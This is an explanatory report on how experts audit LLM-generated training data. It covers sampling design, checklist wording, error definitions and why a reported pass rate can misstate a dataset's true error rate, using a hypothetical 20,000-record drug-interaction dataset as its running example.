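# Expert verification of LLM-generated training data: samples, checklists and the meaning of a 100 percent pass rate

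## How experts check machine-generated training data

In expert verification of training data, people who know a subject, such as pharmacists, lawyers or circuit engineers, judge the examples from which a machine-learning model will learn. This report covers examples written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers use such examples mainly for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to adapt it to one field or task. Because a dataset often holds thousands of examples and an expert's time is expensive, experts usually check a small sample, and the developers publish the share that passed.

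### Why a model writes the data

An LLM can produce training data by writing new material, such as exam questions with worked answers, or by extracting facts from existing documents and putting them into a fixed form. *Medicines, Diseases, Indications, and Contraindications (MeDIC)*, which describes a resource for finding new uses for old drugs, used an LLM to search US drug labels for the diseases that each drug treats.

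Developers use LLMs to generate training data in large part because human annotation is expensive. Privacy rules, the need for expertise and the price of annotation all keep human-labelled data scarce, according to *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026). *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that real-world sources are gradually running out. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how papers in natural language processing (NLP) report their human annotation, gives prices for both human and machine labour. The researchers described 72 annotation tasks by hand, with at least two people to a paper, for an estimated 6,300 euros in staff time, or roughly 88 euros a task. Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro then described 2,667 tasks for 8,300 euros, or roughly 3 euros a task.

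Checking has not kept pace with the growing use of model-generated data. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) sampled dataset papers from major AI conferences and found the share with model-generated data rising at all of them. They also complain that many of these datasets lack solid quality assurance and enough human oversight. In *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 medical studies of LLM-generated data and found that only about half had people evaluate the data.

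### From generation to release

Researchers usually generate the data, filter it automatically, have experts check a sample, and then release it. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) follows this order fairly closely. The team split 20 textbooks into about 2,690 subsections. For each subsection, one LLM agent wrote a question, a second answered it and recorded its reasoning, and a third cleaned up the result, for example by replacing "see Eq. (3)" with the equation. After the team filtered out duplicates and obvious errors, 15,310 records remained, and people checked 500 of them. Other researchers can get the dataset on request for academic use if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

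The filters in the second step can be quite elaborate. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples built from a frozen set of drug-interaction facts. The LLM only turns the facts into a consultation and does not decide whether the drug counts as safe. Automatic checks then remove duplicates, consultations that give away the answer, and pairs of examples whose medical conditions do not match. These checks take little effort and remove much of what would waste an expert's time. But software can detect an empty severity field far more easily than a "moderate" that should be "severe", so experts are needed to catch errors of the second kind.

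### A running case: 20,000 drug-interaction records

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model to answer questions about drug interactions, where one medicine changes the effect of another. An LLM drafts 20,000 records, each with 20 fields such as the two drugs, the severity, the mechanism and the advice to the prescriber. Two pharmacists check 100 of the records and pass all 100. The company then announces that experts have verified its dataset, with a 100 percent pass rate.

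Nobody has looked at the other 19,900 records. Sampling is sensible here, because checking all 20,000 at five minutes each, which is quick for 20 fields, would take one pharmacist about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Checking 100 takes a little over eight hours. How far the company's figure can be trusted depends on how the company did the sampling.

It is unclear whether the pharmacists compared all 20 fields with a reference work or read each record through and found it plausible. How the company chose the 100 records also matters. If it took the first 100 that the model produced, or the best-known drug pairs, the result may greatly overstate the quality of the rest. The pharmacists may also have missed errors because they had the model's answer in front of them, which can pull a reviewer towards agreeing with it. Even if none of these problems applies, 100 records without an error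 are still compatible with an error rate of almost 3 percent, or about 600 bad records.

### Records, rates and populations

A record is one item of the dataset, such as a question with its answer or, here, a row of 20 fields. The population is the full set of records that a claim is about, and the sample is the part that reviewers examine. If the population has N records and D of them fail the criteria, then

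error rate = D / N.

If reviewers examine n records and reject x of them, then

pass rate = (n − x) / n.

In the running case, N is 20,000, n is 100, x is 0 and D is unknown. The pass rate can misrepresent the error rate for two reasons. The sample may differ from the population, and x counts only the errors reviewers reported, which may be fewer than the sample contains. A record passes only if it meets every criterion, so one wrong field out of twenty should fail it.

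Researchers have to define the sampled population carefully, especially with extracted data. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, researchers used an LLM to find passages where a patient stopped taking a drug, and the reasons for stopping. A medical expert confirmed 93 of 100 extracted passages for diabetes drugs and 98 of 100 for statins. Those samples contained only what the model had found, so they could not show what it had missed. The researchers therefore drew another 100 documents per drug group in which the model had detected no reason. The reviewers found no missed case that had both a reason and the right drug, and the researchers concluded that they could not accurately estimate how often the model missed one. The pharmacists' sample has the same limitation, because if the model never recorded a dangerous interaction, no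 sample of the 20,000 records will include it.

### What the expert does with a record

"Verified by two pharmacists" could describe different kinds of work. The most common reading is that the expert checks an existing answer. In *SafeRx*, a medication-safety framework, for example, pharmacists see a drug-interaction record on a dashboard, with its severity and the recommended management, and approve, reject or modify it before publication.

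An expert can also produce an answer independently, which someone then compares with the model's. This takes more work, since the expert has to do the whole task. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested their extraction pipeline, annotators read the papers and filled in the same 26 categories as the model. The best model matched the final human labels 79.9 percent of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2 percent of the time. So when an expert and the model disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong, and someone has to find out which of the two is.

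When two experts disagree, a third person usually settles it. In *RoadMapper* (2026), two experts checked whether a model had extracted material from dissertations faithfully, and another expert arbitrated when they differed. If the two pharmacists each checked a different 50 records, they had no chance to disagree, so their perfect score means less than one from two people who each judged all 100.

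### Estimating, deciding and repairing

Audits of this kind serve different aims, and a design that suits one can be useless for another.

To estimate the quality of a dataset, a developer needs an honest count of the errors in a random sample large enough for the precision wanted. This gives an estimated error rate with a margin of error. To decide whether to release the dataset, the developer also needs to set, before the check begins, how many records to check and how many errors to tolerate. If the company in the running case never settled how many failures would have stopped the release, the pharmacists' check was a poor basis for that decision.

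Checking the records most likely to contain errors is a better way to find and fix mistakes than checking a random sample, in which most records will be fine. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one way to do this, which is to have people inspect the samples to which a model gives low confidence scores. Physicians working on *MeDIC* reviewed its output repeatedly and found, among other faults, several salts of the same drug listed separately. The developers then used these findings to improve the instructions to the model.

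A targeted search does not measure how common a problem is in the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues ran one alongside their random check. Software flagged 236 records whose wording was close to the source textbook, and people read all of them and removed 140 as near copies. The removed records made up 59 percent of those flagged but less than 1 percent of the dataset.

### How well dataset makers have checked their work

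The best baseline is a survey that predates most LLM-generated data, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023). It covers 591 publications that introduced text datasets, taken from a list of datasets as of November 2022. Of these, 314 involved human annotation or validation. Only 18 percent of the publications with human annotation gave an error rate. The median number of records inspected was 200. The researchers found no publication that gave a reason, statistical or otherwise, for its sample size. Most used a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a percentage of the dataset, such as 5 percent. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 records, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

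Their sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so they regard their figures as optimistic. The 293 datasets that came from algorithms or existing sources, without human annotators, are the closest in the sample to today's practice. People validated only 16 of these. Ten have a reported error rate, ranging from 1.4 to 16.6 percent.

One case in the survey is TACRED, a relation-extraction dataset whose labels give the relation between two things named in a sentence, such as a person and an employer. Its creators inspected 300 records and estimated that about 6.7 percent were wrong. A later team estimated around 50 percent from a smaller and biased sample. A third team checked every record and arrived at 23.9 percent.

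The small sample is not a good explanation for this discrepancy, though Klie and colleagues draw a lesson about sample size from it. If 23.9 percent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 wrong ones, give or take 15. The creators' estimate corresponds to 20, a shortfall that chance would almost never produce. More likely, the first inspectors used a looser definition of an error, missed some errors, or did not draw their sample at random. If they had inspected 3,000 records in the same way, they would probably have reported the same wrong figure with more confidence.

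The analog-circuit audit is a fairly ordinary recent example, and better than the median in the survey. Chen and colleagues drew 500 records at random and found 455 of them, or 91 percent, correct and well formed. Of the other 45, two had formatting faults and 43 had factual errors or hallucinations (content the model had made up). The automatic filters had evidently caught most of the formatting faults, and spotting the errors they missed took knowledge of circuits. Allowing for sampling error, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 7 and 12 percent, or 1,000 to 1,800 records, and correcting the 45 would hardly change that. The audit's weakness is that the paper identifies the checkers only as "we" and does not define what counted as correct.

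The 91 percent result is more informative than the pharmacists' 100 percent because it rests on five times as many records and the checkers showed that they could find errors. The closest real counterpart to the running case is *MeDIC*, where a check of 100 random label sections found 96 fully satisfactory. In the other four, the model had made errors that a developer can act on, adding either a disease that the label mentions but the drug does not treat, or a use that appears nowhere in the text.

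Reporting has improved since 2018, though unevenly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published up to 2025. The researchers who ran these tasks stated the number of annotated items for 86.0 percent of them, but released their annotation guidelines for only 34.1 percent and mentioned annotator training for 18.7 percent.

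## Writing the checklist and defining an error

The two pharmacists in the running case may have had only a general question to answer, such as "Is this record good?" One could take that to mean that nothing in the record would harm a patient, and the other that all 20 fields agree with a reference work. They could then disagree about a record without either being wrong. A checklist breaks the general question into smaller ones, called criteria or items, that two experts would answer the same way. It also defines what counts as an error, so it partly determines the pass rate before anyone reviews a record.

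### Yes-or-no questions about one property

On a Likert scale, a reviewer might rate accuracy from 1 to 5. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring guides for LLM output, calls these scales the most common choice but too subjective to reproduce well. Two pharmacists may give the same answer a 3 and a 4, and someone still has to decide whether a 3 is good enough.

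Yes-or-no questions avoid much of this. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, researchers split broad ratings of answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity into small yes-or-no questions, and used only a small set of them for each answer. Both experts and non-experts agreed with each other more often than on Likert scales, and took about half the time. The format also works for very large sets of criteria, such as the 48,562 that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a test of medical dialogue.

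Each item should cover a single property. "Are the severity and the mechanism correct?" has no right answer when only one is correct. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* when they deleted facts from clinical notes to test whether a model would notice. Some of their targets named several things at once, such as a patient's surgical and medical history, so it was unclear which passages to delete.

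A question about one property can still be ambiguous. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a member of the research team who had not worked directly with the study's participants applied their criteria to the images and read one as a ban on all embellishment, which was stricter than its designer had intended. A short trial before the audit can catch such problems. Both pharmacists could apply a draft checklist to the same 20 records from outside the audit sample, then rewrite every item on which they differ.

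### One vague item rewritten as three

Suppose the company's draft checklist contains the item "The severity and advice are accurate and complete." A better version would have three items, and the pharmacists would answer each one "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

| Question | Answer "no" if | Evidence to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Does the severity field match the grade in the chosen reference work? | The grades differ, even by one step | The reference grade and the entry it comes from |
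| Does the reference entry support every action in the advice field? | Any action lacks support or contradicts the entry | The supporting passage for each action, or the action without one |
| Does the advice field include every action that the entry recommends? | Any recommended action is missing | The list of recommended actions, with missing ones marked |

The company has to name the reference work, with its edition or date, because two works may grade the same interaction differently. A record that repeats an error in the reference will still pass, so the pharmacists need a place to note when the reference looks wrong. Someone can then investigate without changing the scoring rule halfway through.

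The evidence column lets a third person check the pharmacists' work. Fox and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they had a model list the facts a clinical note should contain. Each entry had to state one fact and quote the supporting words from the transcript, in 25 words or fewer. Reviewers should record evidence for "yes" answers as well as "no" answers. Otherwise, passing a record takes less work than failing it.

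"Cannot tell" is for cases such as a rarely used drug that the reference work does not cover. Without this option, pharmacists have to guess, and they will probably guess in the record's favour. If they pass 90 records and cannot decide on ten, the pass rate is 90 percent, because the ten have not met the criteria. Leaving those ten out of the count would raise the rate to 100 percent.

### Rules for structured fields

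A good published example of rules for structured data comes from Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, a dataset of information that LLMs extracted from web pages. Each record follows a schema, a specification of the fields and the type of value each may hold. For a test set of 100 records, three of the researchers checked every value against the text that the model had seen. Their rules were to:

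- correct wrong or paraphrased values by copying from the page
- fill in a missing value if the page contains it
- replace a value that the page does not support with null, the marker for an empty field
- use null when the page lacks the information
- use no outside knowledge
- keep the record within its schema
- note ambiguous cases.

These rules settle many questions that careful people would otherwise disagree on. Because the rules ban outside knowledge, checkers compare each record only with the page, and a record that accurately copies a wrong price counts as correct. This makes sense for extraction, where the aim is to reproduce a document, but it would work poorly for the drug-interaction records, which the model drafted without a source document and which must be accurate about the drugs themselves.

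Under the strict rule on paraphrases, the researchers changed 272 of 858 values (31.7 percent) and edited 77 of the 100 records. Some of those edits may have replaced an acceptable paraphrase with the exact wording. A team that accepted paraphrases would have made fewer changes to the same records.

### Wrong content and missing content

Reviewers often disagree about whether an omission is an error. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 items from a test set for LLM evaluation were annotated a second time. The two rounds had a Cohen's kappa of 0.622 on factual accuracy, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The disagreements typically came from borderline cases in which only one annotation counted an omission as a factual gap. With separate checklist items for wrong and missing content, neither annotator would have had to decide whether an omission counted as a factual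 error.

Omissions can also be harder to notice. Fox and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a single flaw, and recorded how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79 to 94 percent when the flaw was added or altered content, but 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions.

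People may not share this weakness. In another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors. The third item in the table above is useful either way, because a pharmacist who has to list the recommended actions no longer relies on noticing an omission.

### How serious an error is

A wrong severity grade and a misspelt brand name are both errors, but only the first is likely to hurt someone. Grading errors by severity lets a developer distinguish between them, if reviewers grade consistently. Fox and colleagues tested this consistency by having two LLMs from the same family, without written guidance, grade how much it would matter if a clinical note got each of 171 details wrong. The models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.177). One model graded 52 details as being of middling importance, and the other graded 37 of those as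 critical.

The researchers then wrote a rubric, a scoring guide with definitions and examples, for three grades. Graders apply these tests in order:

1. If the next clinician would plausibly do something different because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safety net or creates a later risk, it is also critical.
3. If the error materially weakens the note as a clinical record, it is supporting.
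4. Any other error is peripheral.

A grader who is torn between two grades takes the lower one.

With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the pair of graders and the set of details changed along with the guidance. When the researchers returned to the original, harder method of matching details, agreement with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the gain. The evidence from people is limited but encouraging. A clinician who wasn't involved in the study applied the rubric to 12 findings, matched the existing grade on nine and was one grade away on the other three.

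The rubric also made the graders harsher. One model family rated 64 percent of a set of details as critical with the rubric and 51 percent without it. A company that blocks a release over critical errors should therefore settle the wording of its grades before the review starts.

In the drug-interaction records, writing "moderate" instead of "severe" would be a critical error, because a prescriber might go ahead with a combination that the reference advises against. Omitting a mechanism detail that doesn't affect treatment would be a supporting error, and failing to capitalize a brand name would be a peripheral one.

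### From answers to a verdict

After reviewers answer every item, a scoring rule turns their answers into a pass or a fail. The strictest common rule is the veto rule, under which a record fails if it fails any single criterion. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* to audit about 16,000 legal questions with model-written answers. Three lawyers assessed 100 randomly chosen cases for correct legal provisions, helpful advice and practical applicability, and judged less than 4 percent of them to be low quality.

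The veto rule suits training data well, because citing the correct statute does not make up for harmful advice. But the rule is only as strict as its criteria. The lawyers could look up the legal provisions, but they had nothing obvious to check an answer against when judging whether it was "helpful" or "practically applicable", and a generous reader will seldom fail an answer on either criterion.

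Hu and colleagues also do not say how they combined the three lawyers' verdicts, which can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose each lawyer rejects four of the 100 cases, and no two reject the same one. Then 12 percent of the cases fail if one objection is enough, and none fail if a majority has to object.

Some evaluations add up points instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes SedarEval, which awards points for required content and deducts them for errors. This helps a developer see what went wrong, since a right answer with faults elsewhere needs different repairs from a wrong but partly useful one. Adding up points is less suitable for deciding whether a record may enter a training set, because points for a good explanation can offset a dangerous mistake.

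### Correct fields and correct records

Under a veto rule, a dataset in which nearly every field is right can still contain many bad records. If each of m fields is correct with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, then

share of fully correct records = p^m.

For 20 fields that are each 99 percent correct, this gives 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. In the company's dataset, about 3,600 of the 20,000 records would contain at least one wrong field. At 97 percent per field, only 54 percent of the records would be fully correct, as *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) calculates for records that a model extracts field by field. The paper's formula does not require independent errors, because each probability in the product is the chance that a field is correct given that all the earlier fields are correct.

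In practice errors often cluster, since a model that confuses two drugs will probably get several fields wrong at once. With 99 percent of fields correct, the company's dataset has 4,000 wrong fields out of 400,000. If each is in a different record, 4,000 records contain an error and 80 percent are fully correct. If the errors are concentrated in 200 records where every field is wrong, 99 percent are fully correct. The true share can't be calculated from the field-level rate alone, but it would be close to 80 percent if errors were independent.

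*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports both field-level and record-level accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-5 extracted seven kinds of information from financial texts, it got 94.9 percent of the fields right and 70 percent of the documents entirely right, almost exactly the 69 percent expected if errors were independent. On a second task, with 56 categories of personal information, it got more fields right (97.9 percent) but fewer documents entirely right (46 percent). If the errors had been independent, only 30 percent of the documents would have been entirely right, so the errors were clustered.

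Empty fields can inflate the field-level rate. Few documents are likely to contain all 56 kinds of personal information, and the model gets credit for every field it correctly leaves blank. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) scored the extraction of 185 fields from ultrasound reports and also counted a field as correct if both the model and the reference marked it as not mentioned. It calls the average share of correct fields in a report "report-level accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the share of reports without an error. A clinical research assistant scored 98.4 percent on this measure, or about three wrong fields per report.

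The error rate per field and the error rate per call can move in opposite directions. For *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), experts re-checked every form field an AI system had filled in during a sample of its calls. In one period, they corrected 0.117 percent of the fields, and 0.58 percent of the calls needed a correction. In the other, they corrected a larger share of the fields (0.17 percent), but a smaller share of the calls needed a correction (0.44 percent).

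If 99 percent of the fields in the company's dataset were correct and errors were independent, 100 records would contain about 20 wrong fields. They might be spread over 18 records, two of which have two errors each. Suppose that four of the errors are critical and fall in different records. The company could then report any of these figures:

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of fields that are correct | 99 percent |
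| Records with all 20 fields correct | 82 percent |
| Records with no critical error | 96 percent |
| Records with at least 18 of 20 fields correct | 100 percent |

So the company could have announced a 100 percent pass rate even if the pharmacists had found all 20 errors. If the pharmacists applied a veto rule to all 20 fields and found no errors, either the error rate per field is well below 1 percent or they missed some.

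### How the criteria set the pass rate

*VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that two verdicts on the same kind of output can differ widely. The paper describes a system that writes mathematics questions for the final school year in Vietnam. A model drafts each question and then checks it under instructions to act as a strict teacher. A question must pass three checks in a row, and the model may revise it up to three times after a failure. The researchers ran the system with two different models on the same 50 assignments, and 47 questions (94 percent) passed each time.

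Mathematics educators then reviewed 44 questions from one model and 39 from the other, without knowing which model had written them. They passed 56.8 percent of the first model's questions and 56.4 percent of the second's. To pass, a question had to be mathematically correct, test the intended part of the curriculum, and score at least 4 out of 5 both for matching the required level of difficulty and for being clear enough to use in an exam.

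Level and clarity explain most of the gap between 94 and 56 percent. The educators found about 94 to 96 percent of the questions correct and about 95 percent in line with the curriculum. Even if no question failed both criteria, nearly nine in ten met both. Roughly a third of the questions therefore failed only on level or clarity. Two reviewers considered one question correct and at the right level but gave it 2 out of 5 for clarity, and one of them noted that its solution did not follow the usual high-school method. The educators may also have been better judges than the model, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. But if the educators had checked only correctness and curriculum fit, they would have reported a pass rate of around 90 percent.

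Pass rates can differ even more when one of the criteria is purely formal. Brach and colleagues discarded any draft that failed an automatic check against its schema, so the 100 drafts they reviewed had a 100 percent pass rate on that check, but only 23 percent needed no edits.

Stricter scoring is not always more accurate. In *ExtractBench* (2026), models extracted sports results into JSON, a structured format. The output was valid JSON in 90 percent of attempts, but the pass rate was only 12.5 percent. Much of the shortfall arose because the scoring penalised differences in how the models arranged the athletes' records, even where most of the values were right. A developer who cares only about the values would learn little from the pass rate.

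A pass rate therefore depends on the checklist and the scoring rule. We can't tell from the lawyers' 96 percent and the educators' 56 percent which model wrote better material. The drug-data company could raise its pass rate without changing any of its 20,000 records by deleting the checklist item about missing advice. Because a team that drops items it calls "unreasonable" after seeing the failures can reach almost any pass rate, the company should finalize the checklist before the review and publish it with the result.

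### Short and long checklists

A short checklist costs less and tires experts less. At the five minutes per record estimated earlier for the pharmacists, checking 20 fields leaves 15 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find the right entry in a reference work. At one minute per field, 100 records would take about 33 hours instead of eight.

*A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* is better evidence for yes-or-no questions than for short checklists, because it compared its small sets of yes-or-no questions with Likert scales. The questions were more consistent and also faster to use, partly because those that did not apply to the answer being evaluated were left out. Google Research describes the purpose of the work as breaking complex questions into granular ones, which usually makes a list longer.

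Under a veto rule, a longer checklist also fails more correct records. If a reviewer wrongly answers "no" to one item in 100, a checklist of 20 independent items will fail 18 percent of perfect records (1 − 0.99^20). A long list of loosely worded items can therefore understate the quality of a good dataset.

The argument for a long checklist is that reviewers are more likely to examine a property if they have to give an answer about it. Goh and Mueller saw this with LLMs as reviewers. A model tended to overlook mistakes in certain fields when it gave one score to a whole record, but caught them when it had to score each field separately.

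One VeriMath question suggests that people have the same problem. It is a multiple-choice question about the equation of a plane, and its options include 5x − 2y − 3z = 0 and −5x + 2y + 3z = 0. Multiplying either equation by −1 gives the other, so both options are correct, but the answer key lists only the first. Two reviewers rated the question mathematically correct. Their form included a flag for questions with several valid answers, but a reviewer can leave a flag unmarked without considering it. If the form had asked "Is exactly one option correct?", they would have had to answer.

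Coverage seems to matter more for the drug-interaction records, because an error in an unchecked field can reach a patient. To keep the work manageable, the company can use software to check formats and permitted values, which removes some items from the pharmacists' list. The pharmacists can then answer the critical items, such as severity and missing advice, for all 100 records, and the full list for a randomly chosen 30. They should complete the list even after a record has failed, since stopping at the first "no" saves time but hides how often the other fields are wrong. The company would then report two pass rates, one for the critical items and a less precise one for the whole record.

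## Drawing the sample

The checklist sets out how the pharmacists judge each record. How the company picks the 100 records determines whether the pharmacists' result applies to the other 19,900. The company has to list the population, freeze the dataset, choose a sampling unit and draw the sample at random, in that order.

### From a frozen list to a random draw

Auditors of medical bills follow much the same steps. CMS, the agency that runs the US health insurance programme Medicare, checks samples of claims to estimate how much it has overpaid a doctor or supplier. Its *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) distinguishes the universe, all the claims under review, from the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws. The two can differ, for example because the auditor leaves out claims that someone has already reviewed. A later revision,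 *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), clarifies that the estimate covers only the frame.

For the drug-data company, the frame is a file with one numbered line for each of the 20,000 records. If a faulty export drops 600 of them, even a random draw cannot select those 600. Freezing the dataset means nobody edits, adds or regenerates records after the list is made. The company can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the contents. Buyers can then confirm that they received the same file the pharmacists sampled.

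The sampling unit could be a field, a record or a whole batch of records. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends a unit large enough that errors in different units are independent, such as a sentence instead of a phrase within it, or an image instead of one box drawn on it. Klie and colleagues tested their methods on CoNLL 2003, a dataset of sentences in which annotators marked names. They counted a sentence as wrong if it had at least one wrong name, which gave 217 wrong sentences out of 3,380, or 6.4 percent. The natural unit for the drug data is the record, since a pharmacist who opens one will read all its fields. The pharmacists then make 2,000 judgments about fields but sample only 100 units.

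Software draws the sample with a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same program, seed and file order always produce the same sample, so CMS requires its auditors to document the seed and, where possible, the program. Even with a recorded seed, the company could have tried ten seeds and kept the most flattering sample. It can rule this out by announcing in advance that the seed will be a number outside its control, such as next week's lottery result.

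### Why hand-picked records are not evidence about the rest

In a probability sample, every unit has a known chance of selection greater than zero, though the chances need not be equal. When someone picks records by hand, the chances are unknown, so nobody can correct for the picker's preferences. A sceptic who chooses obscure drug pairs will probably overstate the error rate, and a developer who chooses famous ones will understate it. Klie and colleagues raise a similar objection to estimating quality from records that error-detection software has flagged.

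Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out how much a set of checked outputs establishes if we assume nothing about the unchecked ones. For a single group, if reviewers check a share f of the records and find a share a of those correct, then

f × a ≤ accuracy of the whole dataset ≤ f × a + (1 − f).

The pharmacists passed all 100 records they checked, but those records were hand-picked and made up only 0.5 percent of the dataset, so the accuracy of the whole dataset could be anywhere from 0.5 to 100 percent. A random sample allows a much narrower range because it is unlikely to differ greatly from the full dataset.

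### Simple random and stratified sampling

In simple random sampling, every possible set of 100 records has the same chance of selection. The company doesn't need to know beforehand where the errors are, and the error rate in the sample directly estimates the error rate in the dataset. The method works less well for small groups within the dataset.

Suppose that 400 of the 20,000 records concern HIV medicines, and that the model got 30 percent of those wrong but only 1 percent of the others. The dataset then contains 120 + 196 = 316 bad records, an error rate of 1.6 percent. A simple random sample of 100 will contain two HIV records on average, but 13 percent of samples will contain none. About one sample in five will have no bad records. So two competent pharmacists could pass all 100 records even though 30 percent of the HIV records in the dataset are wrong.

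Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The two main reasons to stratify, according to Yansaneh's *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, are more precise estimates and guaranteed coverage of important small groups. Precision improves most when units within a stratum are alike and the strata differ from each other.

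To get an error rate for the whole dataset, the company weights each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of the population. If stratum h has N_h of the N records, and reviewers reject x_h of the n_h they check, then

estimated error rate = Σ (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h).

Say the pharmacists check 20 HIV records and reject six, then check 80 others and reject one:

| Stratum | Records | Checked | Rejected | Error rate | Weight | Contribution |
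|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV medicines | 400 | 20 | 6 | 30 percent | 0.02 | 0.60 percent |
| All others | 19,600 | 80 | 1 | 1.25 percent | 0.98 | 1.23 percent |
| Whole dataset | 20,000 | 100 | 7 | | 1.00 | 1.83 percent |

The estimate is about 365 bad records. Without the weights, the company would apply the sample's error rate of 7 in 100 to all 20,000 records and estimate 1,400, nearly four times as many. The company can also get 365 by counting each bad HIV record in the sample as 20 records (400 / 20) and each other bad record as 245 (19,600 / 80), since 6 × 20 + 1 × 245 = 365.

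Twenty records give only a rough estimate of the error rate in the HIV stratum, since six rejections are compatible with a rate from 12 to 54 percent. But even 12 percent would be a good reason to hold those records back. A pharmacist could also check all 400 in about 33 hours, at five minutes per record.

The company still has to decide how many records to take from each stratum. The usual choice is proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the population. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of regulated data in decision-tree models, sampled 1,000 of its 19,405 publications to match their mix of sources. Kalton, Brick and Lê write in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that proportional allocation generally gives estimates at least as precise as those from simple random sampling. For the drug data, though,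 it would yield only two HIV records, too few to learn anything about that group.

Taking extra records from a small stratum can make the overall estimate less precise. Kalton and colleagues describe a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each of two regions, one with 80 percent of the country's population and the other with 20 percent. If the regions are otherwise alike, the 2,000 interviews are only as informative about the whole country as 1,471 from a simple random sample. If the company took half its sample from the HIV stratum, it would have only 50 records to represent the other 98 percent of the dataset. Taking 20 records from the HIV stratum and 80 from the rest is a better compromise. With the error rates assumed here, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an estimate) would be 1.1 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 1.2 for a simple random sample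 of 100.

### Risk-weighted sampling

Risk-weighted sampling gives records a higher chance of selection if they are more likely to be wrong, or if an error in them would do more harm. The pharmacists then find more of the errors that matter, and the company can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each checked record by one divided by its chance of selection. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) proposes grouping documents in which a model makes similar errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns fewer human reviews to groups where an LLM's ratings predict human ratings well. This reduces the number of human reviews most when the predictions are good for some groups and poor for others.

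A model's confidence in an answer is often a poor measure of the risk that the answer is wrong. On MMMU-Pro, a test with questions about images, Choi and colleagues found all eight of the models they studied overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 percentage points. An auditor who checks mainly low-confidence answers will miss mistakes the model was confident about. The researchers therefore use confidence only to sort answers into strata. The estimate is valid even if the confidence scores are badly off, as long as the auditor samples at random within each stratum and weights the results.

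They also measured how much the allocation matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.54 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The researchers treated this score as unknown and estimated it 5,000 times from small samples. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence stratum got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points under proportional allocation. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points. Sorting by confidence therefore helped a little under proportional allocation, but was worse than not sorting when every stratum got the same number of checks.

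Large weights also make an estimate depend heavily on single records. In the HIV example, the one rejected record outside the HIV stratum accounts for 245 of the estimated 365 bad records. If the pharmacists had overlooked that error, the estimate would have been 120.

### Clustered errors and the design effect

An LLM pipeline is more likely to repeat a mistake than people writing records one at a time, because it applies the same prompt, template or source to many records. Suppose the company's pipeline covers 500 drugs and drafts 40 records for each from a single reference passage. If one passage is out of date, all 40 records based on it may contain the same wrong advice. If a template swaps the two drugs in a pair, every batch that uses the template will have the fault.

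In cluster sampling, the company would draw whole batches at random and check some or all of the records in each. Yansaneh explains that household surveys usually work this way because complete address lists are often missing and interviewers can save money by visiting households close together. The drug-data company already has a complete list, but cluster sampling would still save its pharmacists time, since they could look up a drug once and check ten of its records. But ten records from one batch are less informative than ten from different batches.

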